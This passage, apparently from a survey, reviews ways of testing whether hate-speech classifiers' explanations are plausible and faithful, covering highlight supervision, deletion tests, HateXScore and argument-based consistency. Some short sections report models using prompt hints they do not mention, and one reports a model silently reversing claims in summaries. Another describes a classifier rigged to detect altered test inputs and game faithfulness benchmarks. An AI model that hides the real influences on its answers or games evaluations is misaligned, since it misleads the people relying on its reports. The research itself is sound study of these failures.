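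Suppose a post reads "you are all vermin" and people marked only "vermin". If the model spreads its attention evenly, each word gets 0.25 and the average squared error is 0.19, which gives a penalty of 1.9 when multiplied by α. If "vermin" gets 0.8 and the other words get 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.14. When people have marked several words, the penalty can't reach zero, because the shares of attention add up to 1. It is lowest when the model splits all its attention equally among the marked words.

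The table compares versions of BERT on HateXplain, using attention as the model's rationale. Macro-F1 measures how well a model labels posts, averaged over the three categories.

| Version of BERT | Macro-F1 on labels | Token F1 with people | IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on highlights | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.130 |
| Mathew and colleagues' training on soft rationales (2021) | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.120 |
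| Practice at filling in hidden parts of highlights (2022) | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.141 |
| Supervised Rational Attention (2025) | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.539 |

Token F1 rose from 0.41 for the 2021 method to 0.65, while the model labeled posts about as well as before. Muscato and colleagues list the same rise in their 2026 re-implementation, but their figures match the earlier ones to three decimal places, so they probably copied those figures rather than measuring the improvement again.

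The 2021 method is also a weak baseline, because BERT scored higher without any training on highlights. The gain over BERT is 0.15, compared with 0.24 over the 2021 method. But when Eilertsen and colleagues switched off the training on highlights in their own system by setting α to zero, token F1 was only 0.12, far below the 0.50 in the table for what should be much the same model. They took attention from a single part of BERT, which may have put most of its weight on special markers before training. Part of the improvement over earlier methods could therefore come from how they turned attention into marked words.

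About 94 percent of the words marked by the model trained on highlights matched people's, but it marked only 58 percent of the words people did. On HateBRXplain, the Brazilian Portuguese dataset, its token F1 was 0.745. A Portuguese model with no training on highlights reached 0.736 when researchers used SHAP to calculate its rationale. Where people agree closely about which words are offensive, ordinary training on labels may be enough for a model's rationales to match theirs about as well.

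A model can focus on the words people highlighted and still choose the wrong label. One HateXplain post compares letting refugees into a country with letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech and highlighted words including "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Training moved the model's attention towards that comparison and raised its probability for hate speech from 7 to 39 percent. But the model still gave "offensive" a higher probability, 60 percent, perhaps because the post ends with a swear word.

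The training also didn't fix the problem with group names. Eilertsen and colleagues measured how well the model separated toxic posts from normal ones when both mentioned an identity group. The score stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, however strongly they trained on highlights.

### Whether the training changes how models decide

A model can learn to put its attention on the words people marked without relying on them more. BERT has 144 sets of attention weights, called heads, and Eilertsen and colleagues supervised only one of them in their main experiments. The other 143 could keep passing along whatever information the model used before. When they removed the words the trained model attended to, its confidence fell by 0.42 on average, slightly less than the 0.45 for BERT without this supervision. We would expect a larger fall if the human-marked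 words had become more important to the model's decisions.

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained some models on human highlights and others on the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the human-highlighted ones where possible. They used BERT and a newer relative, DeBERTa, on film reviews, HateXplain and a task that involves judging whether a text supports or opposes something.

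Training models to attend to random words often improved their labels as much as training them to attend to human highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that any extra constraint on attention acts as noise and stops a model from memorising its training examples. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that memorising was the only way to learn them. An ordinary BERT began memorising them after about 100 training steps. Models with an attention target did not, whether the target was human highlights or random words.

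The benefit didn't extend to new kinds of hate speech. Training on attention helped models handle texts from other sources on every dataset except HateXplain, and even on the others, random words often helped just as much. These results offer little evidence that human highlights would help a platform prepare a small model for posts from a different site.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also calculated SHAP attributions for up to 100 texts per dataset. Changes in attention didn't show up in the SHAP scores, which suggests the training altered the models' decisions only slightly, or in ways SHAP can't detect.

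Results from Rehman and colleagues complicate this conclusion. They trained two small multilingual models on human highlights and calculated attributions with LIME, which, like SHAP, doesn't use attention. In English, the token F1 of those attributions rose from 0.39 to 0.46 for one model and to 0.47 for the other. The gains were 0.01 and 0.03 in Telugu, and below 0.01 in Hindi. Training on highlights seems able to change which words a model depends on, but not reliably.

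The best evidence that the highlights' content matters comes from an artificial test on film reviews. Herrewijnen and colleagues added a false clue by ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. When three quarters of the training reviews contained the clue, an ordinary BERT relied on it so heavily that its F1 on unaltered reviews was only 0.55. With one form of attention training, using human highlights raised F1 to 0.83, while using random words raised it only to 0.57.

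Training on human highlights gave limited protection. When they reversed the clue, so that positive reviews had question marks, BERT still got almost every review wrong after this training. DeBERTa did better. Its best F1 with human highlights was 0.45, compared with 0.31 when the same form of training used random words and 0.05 without attention training. But that form of training with human highlights also lowered DeBERTa's F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.88 to 0.69.

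Training on human highlights might also help moderation models ignore false clues, such as swear words in friendly posts, but it could instead make the models rely more on those clues. Annotators often mark swear words and group names in offensive text, whereas they never marked the planted punctuation as a reason for calling a film good or bad.

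## Testing whether a rationale reflects the model's decision

Overlap scores can't show whether a model relied on the words it lists, because it may just be good at predicting what people find offensive. Researchers therefore alter the post and check whether the model's label changes as its rationale implies.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores that compare the model's confidence before and after an alteration:

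comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. If the rationale contains the words the model relied on, deleting them should lower p a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. A faithful rationale therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

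Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that this post is offensive: "Women drivers again. No wonder the damn road is blocked." A human reviewer marks "Women drivers". When researchers ask the model which words led to its label, it lists "damn road".

| Words | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's list: "damn road" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
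| Human's marks: "Women drivers" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Two random words, on average | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The human highlight describes the model's decision better than the model's own highlight does. The model responded to the sexism, but the rationale it gave does not reflect that. Because the two highlights share no words, their overlap score would be zero, which could wrongly suggest that the model had missed the sexism.

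The last row is a baseline. Deleting almost any words can lower a model's confidence, and deleting more words usually lowers it further. Researchers therefore need to delete the same number of words at random, many times, and average the results. Deleting the words on the model's list lowers its confidence only slightly more than that average.

Comparing models is easier if we also know how far each model's confidence could have fallen. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) divides comprehensiveness by the fall in confidence when every word is removed. If the example model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.45 on an empty post, comprehensiveness is divided by 0.45, and the two highlights score 0.22 and 0.78.

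DeYoung and colleagues test attributions by deleting the top-ranked 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and averaging the resulting drops in the model's confidence. The table gives their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews.

| How the words were ranked | Match with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
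| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Among the three real methods, the ones that matched people better had lower comprehensiveness. But on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, LIME ranked first in both agreement with people and comprehensiveness.

A low comprehensiveness score doesn't prove that a rationale is wrong. If a post contains two slurs and the model lists only one, deleting that one may not change the label, because the other is enough. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 sort news articles by topic, then deleted the words that a simple statistical classifier found most indicative of the topic. DeepSeek-R1 still got 84.8 percent right, compared with 85.4 percent after random deletions and 84.7 percent on intact articles. It may never have needed those words, or the articles may have contained enough other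 clues. Sufficiency helps in the two-slur example, because the listed slur would still produce the label by itself.

### Models that return only text

Some language models let researchers see the probability of each possible next token. The test then takes four steps:

1. Ask for the label alone, and record the probability of "offensive" as a share of the combined probability of the two labels.
2. Ask which words led to the label.
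3. Delete those words and ask for a label again in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answer. Then do the same with only those words.
4. Repeat step 3 with the human highlight and with many random sets of the same size.

If a model returns only text, researchers can ask it the same question repeatedly with random sampling on, and use the share of "offensive" answers as its confidence. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) used 100 runs per prompt in a related test, which looked for the words in a prompt that led a model to write toxic text. One prompt began "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a", and 24 of 100 continuations by the model OLMo were toxic. Masking "forcing" reduced the number of toxic continuations to 1, and masking "for" reduced it to 0. Since "for" is not a toxic word, the size of the effect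 from masking a word may have little to do with the word's meaning.

Even 100 runs give only a rough figure for one post. If the true shares are 0.90 and 0.80, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.10, as large as the difference. With 20 runs it is about 0.22. Averaging over many posts reduces the error.

When a model gives the same label in every run, researchers can count how often deleting the stated words reverses the label, and compare that with random deletions. This test is cruder because it misses smaller effects. The example model would still lean towards "offensive" at 0.55, so neither deletion would change its label.

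Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests of this kind suit language models poorly. A model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. Altered text can also trigger a refusal. Researchers can deal with much of the first two problems by using repeated runs and random deletions, and they can count refusals separately.

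They also point out that a model may ignore the text and answer from its general knowledge, for example by still predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. But this is more something the test ought to detect than a fault in the test. As they acknowledge, an explanation that credits particular words looks unfaithful if the model gives the same label without them.

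### Text with words missing

Deleting "damn road" from the example post leaves "Women drivers again. No wonder the is blocked." The main objection to these scores is that models are rarely given text like this, so their confidence may fall because the sentence is broken rather than because the evidence was removed. The problem is probably worse for sufficiency, since two isolated words are even less like a post.

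*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) illustrates the objection with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing a word with BERT's mask token gives the model an input that was absent from its sentiment training. Its output then depends partly on tendencies it had before that training, and the word's importance is measured against that arbitrary output.

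Developers could also exploit the difference between normal and altered text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) combines a classifier with a detector for altered text, so that the combined model can behave differently during the test. On medical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking of words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2.

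#### Fluent rewrites

Researchers can replace words instead of deleting them. The rewritten post "Roadworks again. No wonder the damn road is blocked" no longer contains the stereotype but still reads like a post. LIME-LLM, a version of LIME, uses a language model to replace selected words and leaves all the others unchanged. Mihaila and colleagues had the language model write half of its replacements to preserve the classifier's label and half to reverse it.

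They scored the attributions against human highlights, so their results are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. With the same classifier, the score on HateXplain ranged from 0.55 when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting to 0.66 when Gemini 3 Flash did. Some of the resemblance to human highlights may therefore come from what the rewriting model treats as hateful.

Editing texts can introduce new problems. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on published pairs of texts, each an original and a version edited to reverse its label. In one set of reviews, all four models got the same 170 texts wrong, though only about 0.14 such cases would be expected if their errors were independent. These shared errors suggest that the edits left misleading cues in the texts.

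Getting both versions right isn't strong evidence about a model's reasons either. DeepSeek did so for 87.7 percent of the review pairs, close to the 87.9 percent expected if its errors on the two versions were independent (0.955 × 0.920).

#### Soft masking

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) removes part of each token's information instead of deleting whole tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the method sets some of those numbers to zero at random. To measure comprehensiveness, it zeroes about 80 percent of the numbers for a token with an importance of 0.8, and about 10 percent for a token with an importance of 0.1. To measure sufficiency, it keeps about 80 percent of the numbers for the token with an importance of 0.8, and about 10 percent for the token with an importance of 0.1.

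Zhao and Aletras found that these soft scores favoured the more faithful attributions more consistently than outright deletion did. But soft masking requires access to the model's internals, and partly erased words are also absent from the model's training data.

The choice between deletion and soft masking can change which model looks more faithful. Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT on HateXplain's human highlights, Supervised Rational Attention and practice at filling in hidden parts of the highlights. Supervised Rational Attention had the better sufficiency score when they deleted words (−0.01 against 0.07, where lower is better), but the other method did better under soft masking (0.15 against 0.28). The negative score means the model became slightly more confident when it saw only the highlighted words.

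### Necessary words and sufficient words

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses fluent rewrites to give each word two scores. Necessity is how often changing the word reverses the label. Sufficiency is how often the label survives when that word stays and others change. A high sufficiency score means that the word is enough to produce the label, unlike a high score on the sufficiency measure that DeYoung and colleagues use.

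A good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as necessary but not sufficient for labeling "I hate women" as hate speech, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech and merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues hide random groups of words and fill each gap with one to seven tokens from a version of GPT-2 that they trained only on harmless posts. A model also trained on hateful posts might fill a gap near "women" with abuse, and the scores would then wrongly attribute the effect of that abuse to the word "women". They calculate each word's scores from about 100 rewrites, giving more weight to rewrites that change fewer words when scoring necessity. The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works for language models that return only text.

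They applied it to six BERT classifiers, using openly hateful test sentences about women or Muslims. The table compares three of the classifiers. Its last column shows how often each one flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group.

| Training data and label | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta tweets, hate | "women" | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
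| Founta tweets, hate | "Muslims" | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta tweets, abuse | "Muslims" | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson tweets, abuse | "Muslims" | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

The last two classifiers have nearly the same SHAP score for "Muslims", but one of them wrongly flags more than three times as many harmless sentences. Their sufficiency scores do differ, which makes sufficiency useful for testing how a model treats group names. People and models both tend to highlight these names in hateful posts, but a matching highlight can't show whether the name alone would trigger the label.

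Low necessity can reveal the opposite fault. For the classifier trained on abuse in the Founta tweets, "women" had a necessity of only 0.54. That classifier also flagged 37 percent of the test sentences that attacked objects, a category that includes "I really can't stand cauliflower."

These are small classifiers from 2022, and the GPT-2 rewrites varied in quality. A current language model could write better ones, although it might refuse to rewrite hateful posts.

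### Attributions and self-explanations in Portuguese

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* (2026, PROPOR conference), Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva applied a deletion test to HateBRXplain, deleting keywords and measuring how far each classifier's F1 fell. They concluded that SHAP and LIME found more faithful keywords than people or language models did.

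Two of the classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees and work from word frequencies. The other two, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, labeled each comment and then listed the words that justified the label. The table gives the largest fall for each source of keywords, in percentage points. The language models' figures come from the prompt that asked for single words.

| Source of the deleted words | Random forest | XGBoost | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
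|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 before deletion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| SHAP | 39 | 37 | – | – |
| LIME | 28 | 28 | – | – |
| Human annotators | 25 | 27 | – | – |
| The language model itself | – | – | 21 | 22 |
| Seven random words | 19 | 18 | – | – |

The main weakness is the blank cells, which are there because Carvalho and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME only on the tree-based classifiers and collected self-explanations only from the language models. The smaller falls for Llama and Gemma could mean that their lists were less faithful, or that language models cope better with missing words. A random baseline for these two models could settle the question, but there isn't one.

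The methods also differed in how many words they deleted. Llama listed about 2.5 words per comment and Gemma about 4, while the random baseline removed 7 from comments that average 12 to 15 words. SHAP's lists for the random forest averaged nearly 12 words, which would leave little of a typical comment. Carvalho and colleagues counted a comment as "not offensive" when too few words remained, so a long list could lower F1 just by emptying comments.

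The comparison with people isn't quite fair either. Annotators had marked words only in offensive comments, so deleting their highlights left the non-offensive half of the dataset unchanged, while SHAP and LIME selected words from both halves. SHAP and LIME also had 11 or 12 settings each, and the table lists only the most damaging one for each method.

The fairest comparison is between LIME and random deletion on the random forest, because both removed seven words. Removing LIME's words caused a fall of 28 points, and removing random words caused a fall of 19. This is decent evidence that LIME found words the classifier used. The results don't show that attributions are more faithful than self-explanations when both describe the same language model. Brandl and Eberle tested both on the same models and found that the self-explanations were at least as faithful as human highlights.

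The XGBoost results also show that a rationale can be faithful without being plausible. The words SHAP selected overlapped with the human highlights less than random words did (average IoU of 0.12 versus 0.21), yet deleting them damaged the model's predictions the most.

### Written reasoning

A written explanation can name an idea that appears nowhere in the post, so deleting words from the post can't test that idea. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) checks the causal effect of any words an explanation quotes, but the rest of the explanation needs a different kind of test.

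One test is to add a cue to the prompt that could sway the model's answer, then check whether the rationale mentions it. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models wrote elaborate justifications for answers that superficial features of the prompt had determined. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

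Training can make such influences more visible. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a trained model first gives reasons for answering "yes", then writes that it is deferring to the user's opinion, and answers "no".

#### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted influences become less informative as models improve, because better models fall for fewer of them. They test instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the new question, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

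gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, and the rate for the best models was around 7 percent.

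In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the four men.

The questions were about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, not moderation, but the same method would work for offensive posts. If a model says it flagged the post about women drivers because of the stereotype, it should accept the version about roadworks. It should also flag a version that stereotypes men. If it doesn't, its explanation left out that the target's gender mattered.

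#### Reasoning in moderation

Two studies of safety guardrails, which screen chatbot prompts and responses for harmful content, suggest that written reasoning may have little effect on moderation verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) had a guardrail write its reasoning five times for each text, and only 2.5 percent of the verdicts changed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) also found that new reasoning almost never changed the verdict, and that a model trained to give its verdict without reasoning performed as well as one trained to reason first.

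Both papers suggest that the guardrail's verdict may be fixed before it writes anything. That is plausible, but repeated samples from one model will often contain the same arguments, so we would expect stable verdicts even if the arguments affected them. A better test would be to replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and check whether the verdict changes.

*BEAVER* (2025) measures whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. On prompts that could elicit toxic text, when the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, the paper's method certified the answer as risky in 5.8 percent of cases for one model and 3.0 percent for another. On a secure coding task, when the reasoning contained safe code, the answer was risky in 22 and 49 percent of cases. The toxicity figures come from only ten prompts, and consistency between reasoning and answer doesn't show that the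 reasoning caused the answer.

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* tests whether models are consistent about the reasons they give for calling a text toxic. After a model lists its reasons, the researchers show it each one separately and ask whether that reason alone would be enough. The answer should be yes, since one toxic element makes a text toxic. The Llama and Ministral models generally did poorly. An inconsistent model might still have named its real reasons, but its answers give a moderator little basis for predicting its decision when only one of those reasons applies.

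#### Sensitive text

Safety training can change how a model handles sensitive text without the model disclosing the change. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents, some of which contained health misinformation or claims biased against social groups. On these documents, one version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9 percent of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 1.3 percent, but openly refused 46.6 percent of the time.

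Asking for reasoning first didn't reliably expose the changes. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning was most often about the document's structure or style, with no mention of whether the claim was true. Claude's reasoning was more open. For 96.7 percent of the sensitive documents, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report the claim.

These summarization rates don't carry over to moderation, because a summary is supposed to repeat what its source claims, while a moderator is supposed to judge the text. Researchers could look for a similar effect by giving a model one policy that allows reclaimed slurs and another that bans them. If the model gives the same label under both policies but its written reasons cite whichever one is in the prompt, the policy probably didn't decide the label.

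## Scoring explanations written in sentences

Highlights work worst for implicit hate, where no single word is offensive. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, give the example of a joke: "Dark humour is like a job. Not everyone gets it." It contains no insult and names no group, but it relies on a stereotype that links certain racial groups with unemployment. An annotator could highlight "job" or the whole joke, but a reader couldn't tell from either highlight why the joke is offensive. Annotators and models can state the reason in a sentence instead, but researchers then need a way to judge whether the model's reason is the same as the person's, and whether it is a good one.

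### Comparing a model's sentence with a person's

Suppose a reviewer explains the bike post from earlier by writing "The post implies that immigrants steal." One model writes "The post implies that immigrants are dirty." Another writes "It suggests newcomers will take people's property." Only the second model gives the reviewer's reason, but if we count shared words, the first model gets an F1 of 0.77 and the second gets 0.

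BERTScore is meant to compare meanings instead. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. For every token in one text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other, then averages those similarities. Doing this in both directions gives a precision and a recall, which combine into an F1. "Newcomers" can now count as a partial match for "immigrants". The first model would probably still score higher, though, because five of its seven words have an exact match and the mistake is confined to the end of the sentence.

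Raw scores are also high for almost any pair of fluent texts. In theory they run from −1 to 1, but *BERTScore* (2019) reports that in practice they fall in a much narrower range, possibly because of how language models arrange those lists of numbers. The paper's remedy is to score a million pairs of random sentences, take the average as a baseline b, and rescale:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

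If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. Chance and Chang found scores above 0.9 between models that often disagreed about slurs. If those were raw scores, they would look much less impressive on this scale.

Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change which explanation ranks higher. The baseline is also too easy to beat, because random sentences from the web are about different subjects. Two explanations of hateful posts will share words such as "stereotype" and "derogatory" even when their reasons differ. A stricter baseline would compare the model's explanation with a person's explanation of a different post about the same group. If explanations of the same post score 0.91 and explanations of different posts score 0.90, the score mostly reflects the subject.

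Vecchi and colleagues rejected BERTScore for another reason. They cite earlier studies that found racial, gender and religious bias in it, which is a problem for a tool used to judge explanations of hate speech.

#### Where the human explanations come from

Few datasets contain explanations that people wrote. Of the ten earlier datasets that Vecchi and colleagues discuss, seven rely mainly on highlights, and another, HateCOT, consists of explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote and people curated. The main exception is Social Bias Frames, which Sap and colleagues published in 2020. It covers 44,671 posts from Twitter, Reddit, Gab and extremist forums. Crowd workers recorded whether each post was offensive and which group it targeted, and wrote what it implied about that group. The dataset has about 34,000 of these statements.

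An implied statement names the stereotype but doesn't explain how the wording conveys it or which rule the post breaks. The inoffensive posts that Vecchi and colleagues used had no such statements, so the data can't be used to score a model's reasons for leaving a post up. This matters for reclaimed slurs, where the important explanation is often why the post is harmless. Also, because the dataset has been public since 2020, recent models may have been trained on the answers.

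A model can also give a sound reason that none of the crowd workers thought of, which would lower its similarity score. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues argue in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that human annotations can't serve as a gold standard for toxicity because people understand it in too many ways. They add that even with several human explanations per text, nobody has a systematic way to compare a model's explanation with them. This is a good argument against relying on one person's sentence, but a study with no human explanations can't show whether a model objects to the same things as people.

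### HateXScore

Hu and Lee presented HateXScore in March 2026. It scores an explanation by averaging four components, each ranging from 0 to 1, and does not require a human explanation for comparison.

| Component | How an explanation earns the points |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 1 if it states a verdict, such as "text is hateful" |
| Quotation | The change in the model's confidence after masking the words it quotes from the post |
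| Target group | 1 if it names a group on a list of protected groups |
| Consistency | 1 if the quotation and target-group scores fit the verdict |

The default list of groups comes from the United Nations, and users can switch to Meta's, YouTube's or Twitter's. For a hateful verdict the formulas are:

quotation = |p(post) − p(post with the quotation masked)|

consistency = 1 if quotation ≥ 0.3 and target group = 1, otherwise 0

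Here p is the model's probability that the text is hateful. Suppose it is 0.92 for the bike post, and the model writes: "The phrase 'Lock up your damn bikes' implies that immigrants steal. The text is hateful." The explanation states a verdict and, if immigrants are on the list, names a protected group. If masking the phrase lowers the probability to 0.50, the quotation score is 0.42 and the total is

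(1 + 0.42 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.855

If the probability falls only to 0.70, the quotation score is 0.22. That is below the threshold of 0.3, so the explanation loses the consistency point too:

(1 + 0.22 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.555

Most of the difference comes from the threshold. A fall of 0.30 gives a total of 0.83, while a fall of 0.29 gives 0.57. Hu and Lee found that the ranking of models stayed similar for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, so the threshold matters less when comparing models than when judging a single explanation.

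The quotation score resembles comprehensiveness, but it ignores the direction of the change. If masking a friendly phrase raised the probability of hate from 0.60 to 0.95, the phrase would score 0.35 as evidence for a hateful verdict, even though including it had lowered that probability.

Implicit hate is harder to score this way. The explanation "It implies that immigrants steal" repeats no words from the bike post, so it scores 0 for quotation and consistency and can't get more than 0.5 in total. An explanation that quotes the entire post also gets 0 for quotation, to stop models from quoting everything, but the entire post may be the evidence for an insinuation. Hu and Lee don't seem to apply this rule strictly. In one of their examples, Gemma 9B quotes every word of the post "hate white people", but its listed quotation score is 1.

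#### Results for seven models

Hu and Lee tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on six datasets containing 15,965 texts in total. Four datasets are in English (HateXplain, HateCheck, Latent Hatred and HASOC), one is in Chinese (ToxiCN) and one is in Korean (KOLD). The table gives the results for HateXplain, where every model got full marks for stating a conclusion.

| Model | Label accuracy | Quotation | Target group | Consistency | HateXScore |
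|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Mistral labelled posts slightly more accurately than Llama did, but the words it quoted had much less effect on its verdicts. Label accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. The larger Gemma models labelled posts more accurately than the smallest one, but the 27B model's quotations affected its verdicts less than the 9B model's did.

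The overall score is harder to interpret, since a model can raise it by calling posts harmless. For a non-hateful verdict, the quotation score is 1 minus the change in probability. Masking a few words of a post that the model already classifies as harmless usually changes the probability little, so the score is usually high. When Hu and Lee added two worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4o had the highest HateXScore of the seven models on HASOC, 0.93. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it called about 98 percent of the posts non-hateful and caught about 3 percent of the hateful ones. Some of the posts counted as hateful may be merely offensive, since HASOC covers both, but a high score for a model that flags so few posts is still a poor guide for a moderation team.

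#### The formulas for non-hateful verdicts

The printed formulas conflict when the verdict is non-hateful. The quotation score is high when masking the quotation doesn't change the probability, as we would expect for a harmless post. But the consistency check requires a quotation score *below* 0.3 and no mention of a protected group, so an explanation can pass only if masking its quotation changes the probability by more than 0.7. An explanation of a non-hateful verdict can score at most 0.75 overall, and it can reach that score only by failing the consistency check.

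The reported results can't have come from these formulas. On the Korean dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 imply that it called about three quarters of the posts non-hateful, and its explanations named a protected group 99.7 percent of the time. Nearly all the non-hateful verdicts should therefore have failed the consistency check, which would keep the average consistency score below about 0.26, but Hu and Lee report 0.98. The quotation scores don't fit the formulas either. Given GPT-4o's consistency score on HASOC in the main experiment, the average quotation score could be at most 0.43, but the paper reports 0.85.

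The appendix leaves it unclear what the program did. In one example, the model called a post demanding a 75 percent cut in immigration non-hateful. The table lists a quotation score of 0 and a target-group score of 1, but the accompanying text reverses them. Both versions give the same total of 0.5. The code would show what the program did, but the paper doesn't appear to link to it.

A misprint therefore seems more likely than a mistake in the experiments. Hu and Lee may have meant the check to use the change in probability itself, which should be small for a harmless post. That would fix the quotation condition but not the one about protected groups, which must also have differed in the experiments from the printed version. Until they publish the rule they used, it is safer to apply HateXScore only to verdicts that a post is hateful.

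#### The check against three experts

Hu and Lee also asked three experts to judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations in English and Chinese, half for hateful texts and half for texts that were not hateful. The experts decided whether each explanation quoted relevant text that influenced the verdict and whether it named the right group. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.76 among the experts for quotations and 0.73 for groups. With HateXScore added as a fourth rater, the figures rose to 0.78 and 0.75, so HateXScore agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with one another.

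That is a good result for the group component. It is weaker evidence for the quotation component, because the experts could only judge whether the quoted words looked like good evidence. The experts also didn't rate the explanations as a whole, so the check doesn't show that averaging the four components gives a sensible overall grade.

Hu and Lee then looked at posts where the model's verdict contradicted the dataset's label. When the HateXScore was above 0.5, annotators sided with the model 75 percent of the time, and when it was 0.5 or lower, they sided with the dataset 77 percent of the time. A platform could use the score to find labels worth rechecking. But the annotators read the model's explanation before giving their own verdict, so some may have sided with the model because its explanation was well argued. A better test would have half of the annotators judge the posts without the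 explanations.

A high HateXScore doesn't mean the explanation is right. One post reads, "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." The dataset labels it non-hateful. A model labeled it hateful, and its explanation, that "white trash" demeans white people, scored a perfect 1.0. When Hu and Lee changed the quoted phrase to "white bubble", which isn't in the post, the score dropped to 0.5. HateXScore can detect an invented quotation, but not a debatable interpretation of a real one.

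### Argument-based Consistency

Another way to assess an explanation without a human reference is to question the model about it. Mothilal and colleagues treat an explanation as an argument, with a verdict and a list of reasons, and test whether the model stands by it. They took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets, mostly texts that the datasets mark as toxic, and prompted models in three stages:

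1. **Justify:** Ask whether the text is toxic, and for reasons that are "non-redundant and jointly sufficient to justify your decision".
2. **Uphold the reasons:** Show the text and the full list, and ask whether any further reason is required. One prompt asks about reasons in the text itself and another about outside context.
3. **Uphold the stance:** If the verdict was toxic, show each reason alone and ask whether another is required. If it was non-toxic, leave out one reason at a time and ask the same question.

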